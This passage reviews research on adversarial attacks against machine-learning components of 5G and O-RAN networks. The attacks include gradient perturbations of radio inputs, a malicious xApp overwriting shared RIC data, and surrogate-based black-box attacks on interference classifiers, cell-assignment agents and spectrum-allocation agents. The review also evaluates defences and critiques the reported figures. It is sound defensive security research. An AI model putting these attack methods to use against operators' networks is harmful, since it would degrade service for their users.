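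Timing is even harder for the attacker because the base station transmits each pilot in its own slot. 5G allows 5 milliseconds for 64 beams, or about 78 microseconds each, and the attacker would have to change its output at that rate. It would also need all 12 readings to compute the gradient, but once the last pilot arrives, it can no longer alter the first. It might use readings from an earlier search, but this would work only if the phone and its surroundings had barely changed.

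The power limits in these studies apply at the receiver. If the attacker's signal loses 20 dB more than the base station's on the way to the phone, the attacker has to transmit at the same power as the base station for the perturbation to arrive 20 dB below the base station's signal.

The CBRS attack avoids most of these problems because it needs the right timing and power but not an exact waveform. A phone that sends false reports avoids all of them because it delivers the altered value itself.

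Saini, Mohammadi and Gerstacker (2026), in *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders*, attacked simulated 5G receivers in which a neural network estimates each transmitted bit and a conventional decoder then corrects errors. Projected gradient descent (PGD) through the whole chain did hardly better than Gaussian noise of equal power. A function in the decoder becomes almost flat when the receiver is confident, so each of the first few rounds of decoding shrank the gradient by a factor of 10 to 100, which left PGD with almost no gradient to follow. The weak attack is therefore not evidence that the receivers are robust.

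They then computed the loss before the decoder:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max\big(0,\; m - s_j \ell_j\big)$$

Here $\ell_j$ is the network's estimate for bit $j$, positive for 1 and negative for 0, and larger in size when the network is more confident. The true bit $s_j$ is +1 or −1, and the margin $m$ is set to 2. A bit adds to the loss unless the network is right about it by more than the margin, so raising the loss pushes the estimates for uncertain bits towards the wrong value.

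With this change, half of the data blocks failed at −10 dB on one receiver, even though the attacker had computed the perturbations for other channels. Gaussian noise had the same effect only at −1.5 dB, about seven times the power. A model that withstands a standard gradient attack may therefore still be vulnerable to a better-designed one. Saini and colleagues added the perturbation at the receiver's antennas and assumed perfect timing, and they say this is not an attack someone could carry out over the air.

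Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Pilot Injection Against AI-Based CSI Feedback in FDD Massive MIMO Systems*, simulated the path from the attacker to the phone. They attacked channel feedback, in which a phone compresses its estimate of the channel and the base station reconstructs it. The attacker transmits during the pilots, so the phone estimates the channel wrongly. Encryption and error checks on the feedback would not detect this, because the estimate is already wrong when the phone sends it.

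The attacker trains a signal generator in advance on the statistics of its own channel to the phone and on examples of legitimate channels. It doesn't need to know the current state of either channel during the attack. Transmitting 40% as much energy as the pilots, the attacker raised the reconstruction error to 121% of the channel's energy, compared with 9% for Gaussian noise. An all-zero reconstruction would have had an error of 100%.

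Zhai and colleagues then retrained the phone's and base station's networks on attacked pilots, and recomputed the attack against the retrained versions. This is a stricter test than the one for the beam-prediction autoencoder. The defence reduced the error by 42% to 58% across six conditions.

| Study | Attacker's knowledge of the model | Where the perturbation enters | Attacker's knowledge of current conditions |
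|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Full | Phone's readings | Exact readings |
| Khan and colleagues | Full, or a surrogate trained on the same data | Reported readings | Exact readings |
| Saini and colleagues | Full | Receiver's antennas | Exact channel, or none when reusing a perturbation |
| Zhai and colleagues | Full | Attacker's antennas, then a simulated channel | Statistics only |

Zhai and colleagues removed the need for current channel knowledge, but their attacker still had full access to the model and stayed synchronised with the pilots in time and frequency. None of the four studies tested whether real radio equipment could do this.

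## An interference-classifying xApp fed altered data from the shared database

A malicious xApp inside the near-real-time RIC can write values of its choice into the shared database if the operator's access rules allow it, so it doesn't have to predict what will arrive at a distant receiver, as an attacker transmitting by radio must. Sapavath, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Study of Adversarial Attacks on ML-based xApps in O-RAN*, tested this attack on an xApp that recognises interference in a simulated network. Chiejina, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN*, rebuilt the experiment with real radios, added a second type of input and tested a defence. Three researchers worked on both studies.

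### The testbed and the two types of input

Chiejina and colleagues built a laboratory network from one phone, one base station and one jammer. All three used software-defined radios, which do most of their signal processing on an ordinary computer. The phone sent data to the base station at 2.56 GHz over 25 PRBs, or about 5 MHz of spectrum, and the jammer could transmit a steady tone on the same frequency. A separate server ran the near-real-time RIC. The RIC's database followed the O-RAN Software Community's documentation, but the link to the base station used a simplified version of E2 without subscription requests.

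In the first version of the xApp, the base station sends the RIC the last 10 milliseconds of raw radio samples, about 614 kilobytes. A data-processing service turns them into a 128-by-128-pixel greyscale spectrogram and stores it in the database. The xApp fetches the newest spectrogram, and a small image classifier with 163,922 parameters labels it "interference" or "no interference". The classifier's dataset contained 10,000 spectrograms recorded on the testbed, half of them with the jammer on.

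The second version uses four KPIs: the ratio of signal to interference and noise, the bit rate, the block error rate (the share of data blocks that the receiver cannot decode) and the current modulation and coding scheme. The classifier takes each KPI from 15 time windows, for a total of 60 inputs, and has only 6,546 parameters. The researchers collected KPIs every half second to one second, so 15 windows cover roughly 7 to 15 seconds.

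The KPI version probably applies to more networks, because raw samples reach the RIC only if the radio unit passes them on unprocessed. In split 7.2x, the division of work that the O-RAN Alliance specifies, the radio unit does the first stage of processing. Chiejina and colleagues explain that the RIC then has to rely mainly on KPIs.

Sapavath and colleagues used ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on scalograms, which resemble spectrograms but come from a different transform. They trained it once on a public dataset of recorded signals with four labels (no interference and three kinds of interference), and once on 12,000 signals that they generated in MATLAB, with three labels. They used a small web server in place of the shared database.

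### What the base station does with the label

The modulation and coding scheme (MCS) determines how many bits each transmitted symbol carries and how much redundancy the sender adds for correcting errors. A high scheme is fast on a clean channel but fails often on a noisy one. In the testbed, the base station uses the highest scheme it can after a "no interference" label and adapts the scheme to current conditions after an "interference" label. If the attacker hides the jammer, the phone keeps sending at a rate the jammed channel cannot support.

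The harm depends on the testbed's design, which stopped adapting the scheme whenever the classifier reported a clean channel, so a single wrong label removed this protection. Commercial base stations normally adapt the scheme all the time using their own channel measurements, which requires no classifier.

When the 2023 simulated network detected a chirp, a tone that sweeps across frequencies, it switched to a lower-order modulation. When it detected a steady tone, it moved to another frequency. Sapavath and colleagues observed that the attacked classifier often labelled the interference a chirp, and that bit losses then rose significantly. A steady tone mislabelled as a chirp would leave the transmission on the jammed frequency, which probably explains part of the loss.

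### Changing the data before the classifier reads it

The attack on the testbed has to fit between two steps of the normal control loop:

1. The data-processing service stores a new spectrogram or set of KPIs in the database.
2. The malicious xApp reads it.
3. The malicious xApp uses FGSM or PGD to compute a change that makes "no interference" the more likely label.
4. It writes the altered data over the original.
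5. The classifier reads the altered data and returns the wrong label.
6. The RIC sends the base station the wrong setting.

Both studies assume a white-box attacker. Chiejina and colleagues call this assumption highly practical because O-RAN is open, but permission to read and write the database would not reveal another xApp's parameters. Sapavath and colleagues more cautiously present it as a way to study the potential problem.

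Step 4 also depends on the overly broad write access described earlier, since only the data-processing service needs to write spectrograms.

Chiejina and colleagues timed the loop without an attack:

| Step | Spectrogram | KPIs |
|---|---|---|
| Receive data from the base station | 272.0 ms | 52.39 ms |
| Forward data for processing | 132.68 ms | 0.02 ms |
| Process and store | 97.02 ms | 1.07 ms |
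| Classify | 44.03 ms | 2.35 ms |
| Send the command | 0.03 ms | 0.01 ms |
| Total | 545.7 ms | 55.84 ms |

Both totals are below the one-second limit for near-real-time control. The attacker must alter the data after it is stored and before the classifier reads it, but the measurements do not include the length of that gap. The table does give a rough estimate of how long the attacker needs. To find the gradient, the malicious xApp has to run the input forwards and then backwards through the network, which takes at least as long as classifying the input. On similar hardware, FGSM would therefore need at least 44 milliseconds for a spectrogram, and PGD with five steps would need at least 220. For KPIs, the corresponding minimums are about 2 and 12 milliseconds.

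If the malicious xApp is too slow, the classifier reads the unaltered data and classifies it correctly. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* reports that this sometimes happened in tests, even with FGSM.

Only 4 of the KPI classifier's 60 inputs are new each time, so an attacker who alters just the latest readings controls a fifteenth of the input. To change all 60, the malicious xApp would have to rewrite older entries too, or alter each new set of readings for several seconds until they fill the whole history.

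### How far accuracy fell

In these studies, the perturbation limit $\epsilon$ is a fraction of each value's range, so $\epsilon = 0.1$ means each pixel or KPI can change by up to a tenth of its range.

| Study | Input | Accuracy without attack | Attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sapavath and colleagues | Recorded signals, 4 labels | 98.5% | FGSM, larger $\epsilon$ | About 25% |
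| Sapavath and colleagues | Simulated signals, 3 labels | 99.9% | FGSM, larger $\epsilon$ | About 33% |
| Sapavath and colleagues | Simulated signals, 3 labels | 99.9% | PGD, $\epsilon$ = 0.04 | 0% |
| Chiejina and colleagues | Spectrograms, 2 labels | 98% | $\epsilon$ = 0.1 | 0% |
| Chiejina and colleagues | KPIs, 2 labels | 97.9% | $\epsilon$ = 0.1 | 3.7% |

In the 2023 results, FGSM reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing among four or three labels, and a larger $\epsilon$ did not reduce it further. PGD was much more effective with 20 steps. An accuracy of 0% is worse than guessing because the classifier is always wrong.

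The 0% accuracy on the testbed is puzzling, however. Chiejina and colleagues describe an attack that makes jammed signals look clean. Clean signals would still be labelled correctly, so on a test set with equal numbers of both, accuracy could not fall much below 50%. Either the test contained only jammed signals, and the attack hid the jammer every time, or the attack also made clean signals look jammed. In that case, half of the errors are false alarms, which harm the network much less.

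The spectrogram classifier was more vulnerable than the KPI classifier. Chiejina and colleagues attribute this to the number of inputs, which fits Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that many small changes add up. A spectrogram has 16,384 pixels, about 273 times as many values as the KPI input. The two classifiers also differ in design and training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of input size.

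At $\epsilon$ = 0.03, less than a third of the strongest setting, Chiejina and colleagues could already see the difference in a spectrogram. Nobody looks at the spectrograms in an automatic loop, but a program that compared each one with the previous few might detect the change.

Altered KPIs are harder to judge. If the signal ratio had a range of 30 decibels, an $\epsilon$ of 0.1 would allow a shift of 3 decibels, which could easily occur naturally. But the attack changes each of the four KPIs separately, and Chiejina and colleagues did not restrict it to combinations that a real phone could produce.

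### How much the network lost

To measure the effect on the phone's connection, Chiejina and colleagues sent data from the phone for 180 seconds on their testbed and turned the jammer on for the second half. With $\epsilon$ = 0.1, the attack clearly reduced throughput and increased the block error rate for both types of input. They plot the full distributions but do not report average losses, so there is no percentage to compare with the fall in accuracy.

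FGSM reduced throughput slightly more than PGD did. Chiejina and colleagues attribute this to PGD taking longer to replace the newest entry in the database. In the simulated network of 2023, PGD instead reduced average capacity much more than FGSM did. The simulation probably gave PGD as long as it needed. An attack that is stronger on stored data can therefore be weaker in a running network.

A hypothetical example shows why the network's loss of throughput can differ so much from the classifier's loss of accuracy. Suppose a phone gets 10 megabits per second on a clean channel. With the jammer on, it gets 3.6 if the base station adapts the coding scheme and 2 if it does not. If the attacker hides the jammer every time, the classifier misses all of the jamming, and the phone's throughput under jamming falls from 3.6 to 2 megabits per second.

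| Share of time with interference | Throughput without attack | Throughput under attack | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.8 Mbit/s | 6.0 Mbit/s | 12% |
| 5% | 9.68 Mbit/s | 9.6 Mbit/s | 0.8% |

The classifier misses all the interference in both rows, but the user's loss is about 14 times as large in the first. The testbed run resembles the first row, with interference half the time. Chiejina and colleagues used a strong jammer, with gains of 30 to 40 decibels, so that a missed detection would do significant damage. They note that detecting weaker interference needs further work. Weaker interference would be easier to miss even without an attack, but missing it would do less damage.

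False alarms do much less harm in this design. If the classifier reports interference on a clean channel, the base station adapts its coding scheme to the good conditions it finds and should still settle near the highest scheme.

Hiding interference also has an effect only when interference is present. An attacker would have to wait for interference from another source or operate a jammer near the base station as well as an xApp inside the RIC. The jammer alone would reduce throughput, so the malicious xApp adds only the further loss from the wrong coding scheme (1.6 megabits per second in the example).

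### Defensive distillation

Chiejina and colleagues then retrained both classifiers with defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues had proposed for image classifiers and Khan and colleagues tried on beam prediction. In distillation, a student network learns from the probabilities that a teacher network outputs. Developers commonly use it to produce a smaller model, but in defensive distillation the student has the same size and structure as the teacher, so it should run just as fast.

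A classifier first computes a raw score $z_i$ for each label. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and a number called the temperature, $T$, controls how decisive these are:

$$P_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If "interference" scores 4 and "no interference" scores 0, the probabilities are 98.2% and 1.8% at $T$ = 1, and 55% and 45% at $T$ = 20. The second pair is "softer" and preserves more information about how clear each example was.

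The teacher trains at a high temperature. The student then trains on a combination of two losses:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{labels}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{teacher}}$$

The first term measures the student's errors against the true labels, and the second measures how far its probabilities are from the teacher's. With $\alpha$ = 0.1, most of the weight is on the second term. Learning from the teacher's softer probabilities should make the student less sensitive to small perturbations.

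At $\epsilon$ = 0.1, an attack that had been almost completely successful seemed to have no effect on the distilled classifiers. The spectrogram classifier was right 96% of the time and the KPI classifier 98.3%, slightly above the original KPI classifier's accuracy on unaltered data. Throughput was comparable to that without an attack, and the block error rate improved.

Such a complete recovery could mean that the classifier had become robust, or that the attack could no longer find the right direction. To see how the second could happen, let $g(x)$ be the score for "interference" minus the score for "no interference". The classifier reports interference whenever $g(x)$ is positive. Now multiply both scores by a positive number $k$. The classifier becomes more or less confident, but it gives every input the same label as before, so any altered input that fooled it still does. For a jammed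 signal, the gradient that FGSM uses becomes

$$\nabla_x J = -k\,(1-p)\,\nabla_x g(x)$$

where $p$ is the probability of "interference". If $g(x)$ = 4 and $k$ = 20, then $1-p$ is about $10^{-35}$. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds $p$ to exactly 1, the computed gradient becomes zero, and FGSM leaves the input unchanged. The attacker can undo this by dividing the scores by 20 before computing the loss. The neural receivers in the previous section hid their weakness in a similar way, until Saini and colleagues computed the loss before the decoder.

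In the version by Papernot and colleagues, the student trains at a high temperature and runs at $T$ = 1, which enlarges the scores in this way. The student in the O-RAN study trained at $T$ = 1, and the description of the temperatures in the second loss is inconsistent, so it is unclear whether its gradients also vanished. Gradients that shrank without reaching zero would not stop FGSM or PGD, since both use only the sign of each entry. Retraining can also move the boundary between the two labels, but the method does not specifically move it away from attacked inputs.

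Chiejina and colleagues do not state whether the attacker recomputed the perturbations for the distilled classifiers. If they reused perturbations computed on the original classifiers, the test measured only how well those transferred. They also list the Carlini and Wagner (C&W) attack among those still to try. This is an important gap, because Carlini and Wagner had already used that attack to defeat defensive distillation on image classifiers. For a jammed signal, it looks for the change $\delta$ that minimises

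$$\lVert \delta \rVert_2^2 + c \cdot \max\big(g(x+\delta),\, 0\big)$$

The first term keeps the change small. The second falls to zero once the classifier no longer detects interference, and the constant $c$ sets their relative weight. The attack uses the raw scores instead of the softmax probabilities, so its gradient does not vanish when the softmax is overconfident.

*Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* reports that an attack on a similar interference classifier in O-RAN remained effective against distillation, though it needed a larger perturbation. Distillation may therefore make attacks harder without making the classifier safe.

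Chiejina and colleagues also compared distillation with adversarial training, which helped the KPI classifier somewhat and the spectrogram classifier very little. The comparison favoured distillation, because the adversarial examples in the training data had $\epsilon$ = 0.02, while the strongest attacks in the test were five times as large. The researchers would have had to train on larger perturbations to find out which method is better. Elsewhere, adversarial training has the stronger reputation. eCampusOntario's textbook chapter *Mitigating Evasion Attack* lists adversarial training, but not distillation, among three types of defence that have proved resilient. The other two are randomised smoothing (which takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input) and formal verification (which proves that no change within a given limit can alter the output).

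### Checking the data while the network runs

In *Mitigating ML-Driven Adversarial Attacks on xApps Using Dynamic Defense Mechanisms*, Kakani, Habibi and colleagues (2025) placed a separate defence xApp in the RIC to respond to attacks as they happen, whereas distillation changes the classifier once, before the operator installs it. Their open-source O-RAN testbed also ran an xApp that monitored KPIs, a machine-learning detection xApp, and a malicious xApp that altered the KPIs in real time to mislead the detector.

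The malicious xApp used C&W and the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in small steps. The two earlier studies ran PGD without a random starting offset, so their PGD was essentially the same as BIM. C&W reduced the detector's accuracy from 92% to 16%, and BIM to about 10%.

The defence xApp combines three techniques. Sequential anomaly detection looks for readings that do not fit the ones before them. An ensemble combines the outputs of several neural networks, since a change that fools one may not fool the others. Gradient-based heuristics presumably look for inputs to which the model is unusually sensitive.

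With this defence, accuracy under C&W rose to as much as 84%, still 8 percentage points below the 92% achieved without an attack. Kakani and colleagues report 93% for BIM, but they call this figure "attack detection accuracy", so it may measure how often the defence noticed the attack rather than how often the detector was right. The lower result for C&W would make sense if the defence relies heavily on spotting anomalies, because C&W looks for the smallest change that fools the detector.

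This test is harder than the one for distillation because it includes C&W. But the malicious xApp targeted the detector, so the test may have the same gap as the autoencoder test for beam prediction, where the attacker ignored the defence. An attack that also had to pass the defence's checks would take longer to compute, which could help the defender if the new data reaches the classifier before the attack is ready.

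The defence also takes time. The spectrogram loop leaves about 454 milliseconds before the one-second limit, and the KPI loop leaves about 944. An operator could run a fairly slow check on KPIs within that limit, but a 50-millisecond check would nearly double the KPI loop's response time.

In *Securing O-RAN* (2025), Kakani, Balannagari and colleagues proposed a set of security xApps that run in their own containers inside the near-real-time RIC. *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN* (2025) also pairs detectors with automatic countermeasures in the RIC, and covers both forged KPI reports and malicious xApps. But it assumes that the O-RAN Alliance's mechanisms already secure the RIC's internal platform, where the attack on the interference classifier takes place.

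## A connection-management xApp misled by altered signal measurements

A connection-management xApp chooses which cell serves each phone. It makes this control decision itself, whereas the interference classifier only labelled the radio conditions and a fixed rule turned the label into a setting. In *Enhancing O-RAN Security* (2024), Balakrishnan and colleagues at Intel attacked such an xApp in a simulated network of 6 cells and 50 phones.

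### How the xApp assigns phones to cells

The simplest rule connects each phone to the cell with the strongest signal. It doesn't account for how busy the cells are, so one can be crowded while its neighbour is almost idle. For the original Intel design, described in *Connection Management xAPP for O-RAN RIC*, Orhan, Narasimha Swamy and colleagues (2021) trained a model to use both signal and load.

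The model starts from each phone's reports of reference signal received power (RSRP), the signal strength it measures from nearby cells. If phone $j$ receives power $P_{ij}$ from cell $i$ and the noise power is $N_0$, its estimated capacity and data rate per unit of bandwidth are

$$c_{ij} = \log_2\left(1 + \frac{P_{ij}}{N_0}\right), \qquad r_{ij} = \frac{c_{ij}}{n_i}$$

where $n_i$ is the number of phones on the cell. The second formula assumes that a cell divides its resources equally, so every new phone slows down the others. The first ignores interference from other cells.

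A graph neural network then processes the cells and phones as points joined by links. Each phone has a link to its serving cell, and cells that are close together have links to each other. Every point starts with a few numbers, such as the sum of its capacities or data rates. Each layer of the network combines a point's numbers with those of its neighbours, so after several layers a cell's numbers also reflect conditions several links away. The last step reduces all the cells' numbers to a single score, $Q$, for the whole assignment.

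The xApp connects one phone at a time. It computes $Q$ for every connection it could make next and chooses the highest. During training, the reward for a connection is the change it makes to a measure of network performance, $U$:

$$r_t = U(G_t) - U(G_{t-1})$$

Here $G_t$ is the assignment after step $t$. The rewards sum to the final $U$ minus the starting $U$, because the intermediate values cancel. The agent can therefore learn to give one phone a weaker cell if that improves the final assignment.

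$U$ can be total throughput, the balance of load between cells, or coverage, defined as the 5th-percentile data rate, which 95% of phones exceed. Compared with simple rules such as connecting each phone to the cell with the strongest signal, Orhan and colleagues raised coverage by 45% to 140%, depending on network layout, but total throughput by at most 10%. In the 2024 study, coverage rose by 54% on average. The xApp mostly helps the worst-served phones, so they have the most to lose if it fails.

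### How one false reading slows three phones

In this invented example, a network has three phones and two cells, A and B, each with 2 MHz of spectrum. The table shows the data rate each phone would get if it had a cell to itself.

| Phone | Cell A | Cell B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 Mbit/s | 1 Mbit/s |
| 2 | 12 Mbit/s | 1 Mbit/s |
| 3 | 9 Mbit/s | 4 Mbit/s |

Phones 1 and 2 should connect to A. Phone 3 also has a stronger signal from A, but it would have to share A with the other two.

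| Phone 3's cell | Phone 1 | Phone 2 | Phone 3 | Lowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 6 Mbit/s | 6 Mbit/s | 4 Mbit/s | 4 Mbit/s |
| A | 4 Mbit/s | 4 Mbit/s | 3 Mbit/s | 3 Mbit/s |

With only three phones, coverage is roughly the lowest rate, so a well-trained xApp puts phone 3 on B. Suppose an attacker lowers phone 3's reading for B by 2.5 decibels. By the capacity formula, B then appears to offer 2.85 Mbit/s instead of 4, which is less than the 3 Mbit/s available on A, so the xApp moves phone 3 to A.

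Phones 1 and 2 each lose a third of their data rate, although their own readings were correct, and cell B serves no phones. The strongest-signal rule would have made the same assignment, so the false reading has cancelled the xApp's entire benefit.

In the real model, a false reading can spread further because the model uses it in the sums for the cells as well as in the phone's own numbers, and its layers pass it on to neighbouring cells. Balakrishnan and colleagues limit each calculation to the cells reported by the phone requesting a handover and those cells' neighbours within a few links. This also limits how far a single false reading can spread in one decision, but a wrong assignment changes the load that later decisions start from.

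### What the attacker changes, and the damage

Balakrishnan and colleagues alter the RSRP readings and limit each change to a set number of decibels. A limit in decibels is easier to interpret than one set as a fraction of each value's range, because a change of 3 decibels always doubles or halves the power.

Within that limit, the attacker looks for changes to the readings that crowd phones onto one cell. When 50 phones are spread evenly over 6 cells, each phone gets about an eighth of a cell's capacity, but it gets only a fiftieth if all 50 are on the same cell. An attacker who knows the model can follow the gradient of the scores back through the capacity formula to the readings, as PGD does for a classifier.

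The study considers three threat models, which differ in where the attacker alters the signal measurements. As in the earlier attacks, an insider who can write to the shared database has far more control over each reading than a jammer does.

The attacks reduced coverage by as much as 50%. A 35% loss would cancel the xApp's 54% gain, since 1.54 × 0.65 is about 1. After a 50% loss, coverage would be 23% lower than without the xApp. This comparison assumes that the strongest-signal rule is not also under attack, but that rule uses the same RSRP readings.

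Balakrishnan and colleagues tested random noise only on the strongest-signal rule, where it increased coverage. The rule tends to overcrowd some cells, and noise occasionally sends a phone from a crowded cell to an emptier one. But the xApp already balances the load, so noise could well harm it. Because they did not test noise on the xApp, it is unclear how much of the 50% came from the careful choice of changes and how much from the xApp's sensitivity to any measurement error.

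### Adversarial training for an agent

Adversarial training appeared earlier as a way of adding attacked examples to the training data. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* puts it in a more general form, as a problem with two opposing goals:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} J(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner part is the attack, which searches the set of allowed changes $S$ for the $\delta$ that increases the loss most. The outer part is the training, which adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to reduce the average worst-case loss. If the worst-case loss for an input is small enough, no change in $S$ can fool the model on that input. In practice, PGD only approximates the inner search.

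Madry and colleagues' best models correctly classified more than 89% of handwritten digits under the strongest attacks they tried, but only 46% of small colour photographs. They also found that a robust model needs a much larger network than one that only handles clean inputs.

A connection-management agent has no correct label $y$ for each input, and each decision affects the next. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) therefore models an attacker who replaces the true state $s$ in the agent's input with an altered one, $\hat{s}$, from an allowed set $B(s)$. The agent acts on $\hat{s}$, but the results of its action depend on $s$. In the example, the xApp receives a weak signal reading for B, although phone 3's actual signal has not changed.

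For agents that choose the action with the highest score, the method adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

$$\max\left\{\max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \; \max_{a \neq a^*} \big[Q(\hat{s}, a) - Q(\hat{s}, a^*)\big],\; -c\right\}$$

Here $a^*$ is the action the agent prefers in the true state. The inner terms find the allowed change that most favours a different action. The penalty reaches its minimum once $a^*$ leads every other action by at least the margin $c$ under every allowed change. Balakrishnan and colleagues based one of their two defences on this approach, which trains the agent to keep its decision when the readings shift slightly.

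*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) stays closer to the original min-max problem by training a second agent as the attacker. The attacker learns to minimise the first agent's long-term reward while that agent stays fixed, and then the first agent learns while the attacker stays fixed. An attacker trained this way can plan ahead, for example by letting the agent make a harmless decision now that leads to a worse one later. The paper also repeats a result from the earlier work that, under such attacks, there may be no single fixed policy that is best in every state.

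Balakrishnan and colleagues designed their defences against jamming and report 15% better coverage than with no defence, over a range of attack strengths. This recovers only part of the lost coverage. If an attack reduced coverage from 100 to 70, for example, a 15% improvement would raise it to 80.5, recovering about a third of the loss. A real jammer may also interfere with the data itself, and changing the agent's training cannot restore the capacity that phones lose as a result.

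They do not state how much coverage the defended xApp loses when nobody attacks it. The two-cell example shows why there is probably some loss. Suppose phone 3's signal from B really is 2.5 decibels weaker. Moving the phone to A is now correct, but an agent trained to ignore changes of that size would leave it on B, and the lowest rate would be 2.85 Mbit/s instead of 3. The agent cannot tell an attack from a genuine change because it receives the same reading in both cases.

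The extra computation is easier to predict, and most of it happens during training. If the inner search takes ten PGD steps, each training update needs roughly ten additional passes through the network. The defended xApp takes no longer to make a decision unless its designers also enlarge the network.

### An agent that allocates spectrum to vehicles

Ergu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Attacks Against DRL-Based Resource Allocation in Intelligent O-RAN for V2X*, attacked an xApp that divides groups of PRBs among users in vehicles. V2X (vehicle-to-everything) is communication between vehicles, road equipment and the network. The users belonged to three slices: broadband, sensors, and low-latency services such as remote driving. The xApp's inputs included traffic load, transmission power, channel conditions and the amount of data waiting to be sent.

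The agent used proximal policy optimisation, a DRL method that limits how much each training update can change the agent's behaviour. It had trained on 89 hours of experiments on the Colosseum emulator, and the attacks ran in simulation. *Unmasking Vulnerabilities*, an earlier conference paper by Ergu, Nguyen and colleagues, gives the fullest figures, for 4 base stations and 40 users. The attacker had white-box access and a perturbation limit of $\epsilon$ = 0.01.

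| Measure | No attack | FGSM | Policy infiltration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadband data rate | 3.39 Mbit/s | 3.01 Mbit/s | 2.36 Mbit/s |
| Sensor data rate | 0.14 Mbit/s | 0.12 Mbit/s | 0.12 Mbit/s |
| Low-latency data rate | 0.05 Mbit/s | 0.04 Mbit/s | 0.03 Mbit/s |
| Successful allocations | 52,511 | 40,834 | 9,473 |
| Share of attempts that succeeded | 82.58% | 82.01% | 22.26% |

Ergu and colleagues' own attack, "policy infiltration", repeats the FGSM step up to 1,000 times, keeps each input within the limit, and stops when the agent's decision changes. In the vehicle study, it did more damage than PGD. It increased delay for low-latency users by up to 2.5 milliseconds, compared with 0.4 for PGD. The researchers attribute the difference to their attack acting directly on the agent's policy. But the attack they describe changes the same inputs by nearly the same procedure as PGD, so the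 size of the gap is hard to explain.

The packet delivery rate fell from 82.58% without an attack to 22.26% under attack, a drop of 60 percentage points, or 73%. Both papers instead report a 77.74% fall, which is 100 minus 22.26. The name "packet delivery" is also misleading, because the papers define the rate as the share of allocation attempts that succeed.

The 40% loss of data rate comes from the low-latency slice, where the rate fell from 0.05 to 0.03 Mbit/s. Because these rates are rounded to two decimal places, the true loss could be anywhere between about 22% and 55%. The problem is clearer for the sensor slice, where the conference paper reports losses of 26% and 22% but prints rates that fall by only about 14%. The broadband result, a loss of about 30%, is more reliable. It is also much smaller than the 82% fall in successful allocations, so measuring the harm by the agent's failures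 would greatly overstate how much data rate these users lost.

The vehicle study repeats the conference paper's main results, including the fall from 82.58% to 22.26%. The earlier paper described a general mobile network, so these figures provide little evidence about vehicles in particular. The vehicle study does add that the extra delay under policy infiltration shrank from 2.5 to 1.5 milliseconds in heavy traffic.

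Ergu and colleagues suggest that compromised phones or jammers could deliver the attack by faking signal power. The attack algorithm, however, uses the model's gradient to change the agent's inputs directly. A phone could falsify its channel report, but it can only indirectly influence the base station's transmission power or queue lengths. *Adversarial Attacks in AI-Driven RAN Slicing* (2026) considers a more limited attacker, a jammer with a fixed budget that tries to bias a DRL slicing agent. It measures the resulting violations of service guarantees and the network's recovery.

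The losses in the Intel and vehicle studies are not directly comparable, because one study measured the worst-served phones and the other measured the data rate of each slice. Ergu and colleagues did not compare their attacks with random changes of the same size. They recommend adversarial training, limits on input values and independent checks of vehicles' positions, but tested none of them. The Intel study tested a defence, which recovered only part of the lost coverage.

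## Attacks on xApps and rApps without knowledge of the model

The white-box attacks on the interference classifier assumed that a malicious xApp had the classifier's parameters. Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues dropped this assumption in *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*. They attacked a similar classifier on a radio testbed and a power-saving rApp in an emulator.

### What the attacker can observe

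Gajjar and colleagues assume that the attacker knows nothing about the target's architecture, parameters or training data. The attacker also can't send the target inputs of its own, which rules out query-based methods such as HopSkipJump. It can observe the target's inputs and decisions, and alter stored data before the target reads it.

The attacker again needs overly broad access rules to alter the data. To show that operators make such mistakes, Gajjar and colleagues cite a configuration error at Virgin Media O2 that exposed phones' locations and a malware attack at SK Telecom that leaked almost 27 million user records. Both cases involved subscribers' data, so they provide little evidence of how often an application could overwrite KPIs in a RIC.

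Observing an rApp's inputs and decisions is easier than altering them, and may leave no trace. Riggio (2026) explains in *Mapping the rApp Attack Surface* that the O-RAN Software Community's non-real-time RIC sends subscribed data to each rApp at regular intervals. An rApp that copies this data makes no unusual requests, and the platform does not have to log each delivery. A power-saving rApp's decisions are also easy to observe because the network's configuration data shows which cells are on.

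### Training the surrogate

The malicious application trains several surrogate models of different designs on the inputs and decisions it has recorded, and holds back some of these input-decision pairs for testing. It stops training each surrogate when the error on the held-back pairs stops falling. It then keeps the surrogate that agrees with the target most often, computes a perturbation on it, and adds that perturbation to the target's real inputs.

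Gajjar and colleagues used 3,000 observations for the spectrogram classifier and 1,455 for the KPI version. Collecting 3,000 spectrograms at two per second would take 25 minutes. But half of the spectrograms contained interference, so an attacker who waited for it to occur naturally would need longer. If interference were present 5% of the time, collecting 1,500 examples of it would take about four hours.

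The spectrogram dataset contained only 3,000 images, so it is unclear how many of the test images were new to the surrogate. For KPIs, the surrogate used half of the 2,910 records.

### One perturbation for every input

FGSM computes a new change for each input, so the malicious xApp has to run its surrogate every time. A universal perturbation is a single change that the attacker computes once and adds to any input. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that one very small change could make an image classifier mislabel most natural images and also worked well on other neural networks.

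For a classifier $C$, the universal perturbation $u$ must meet two conditions:

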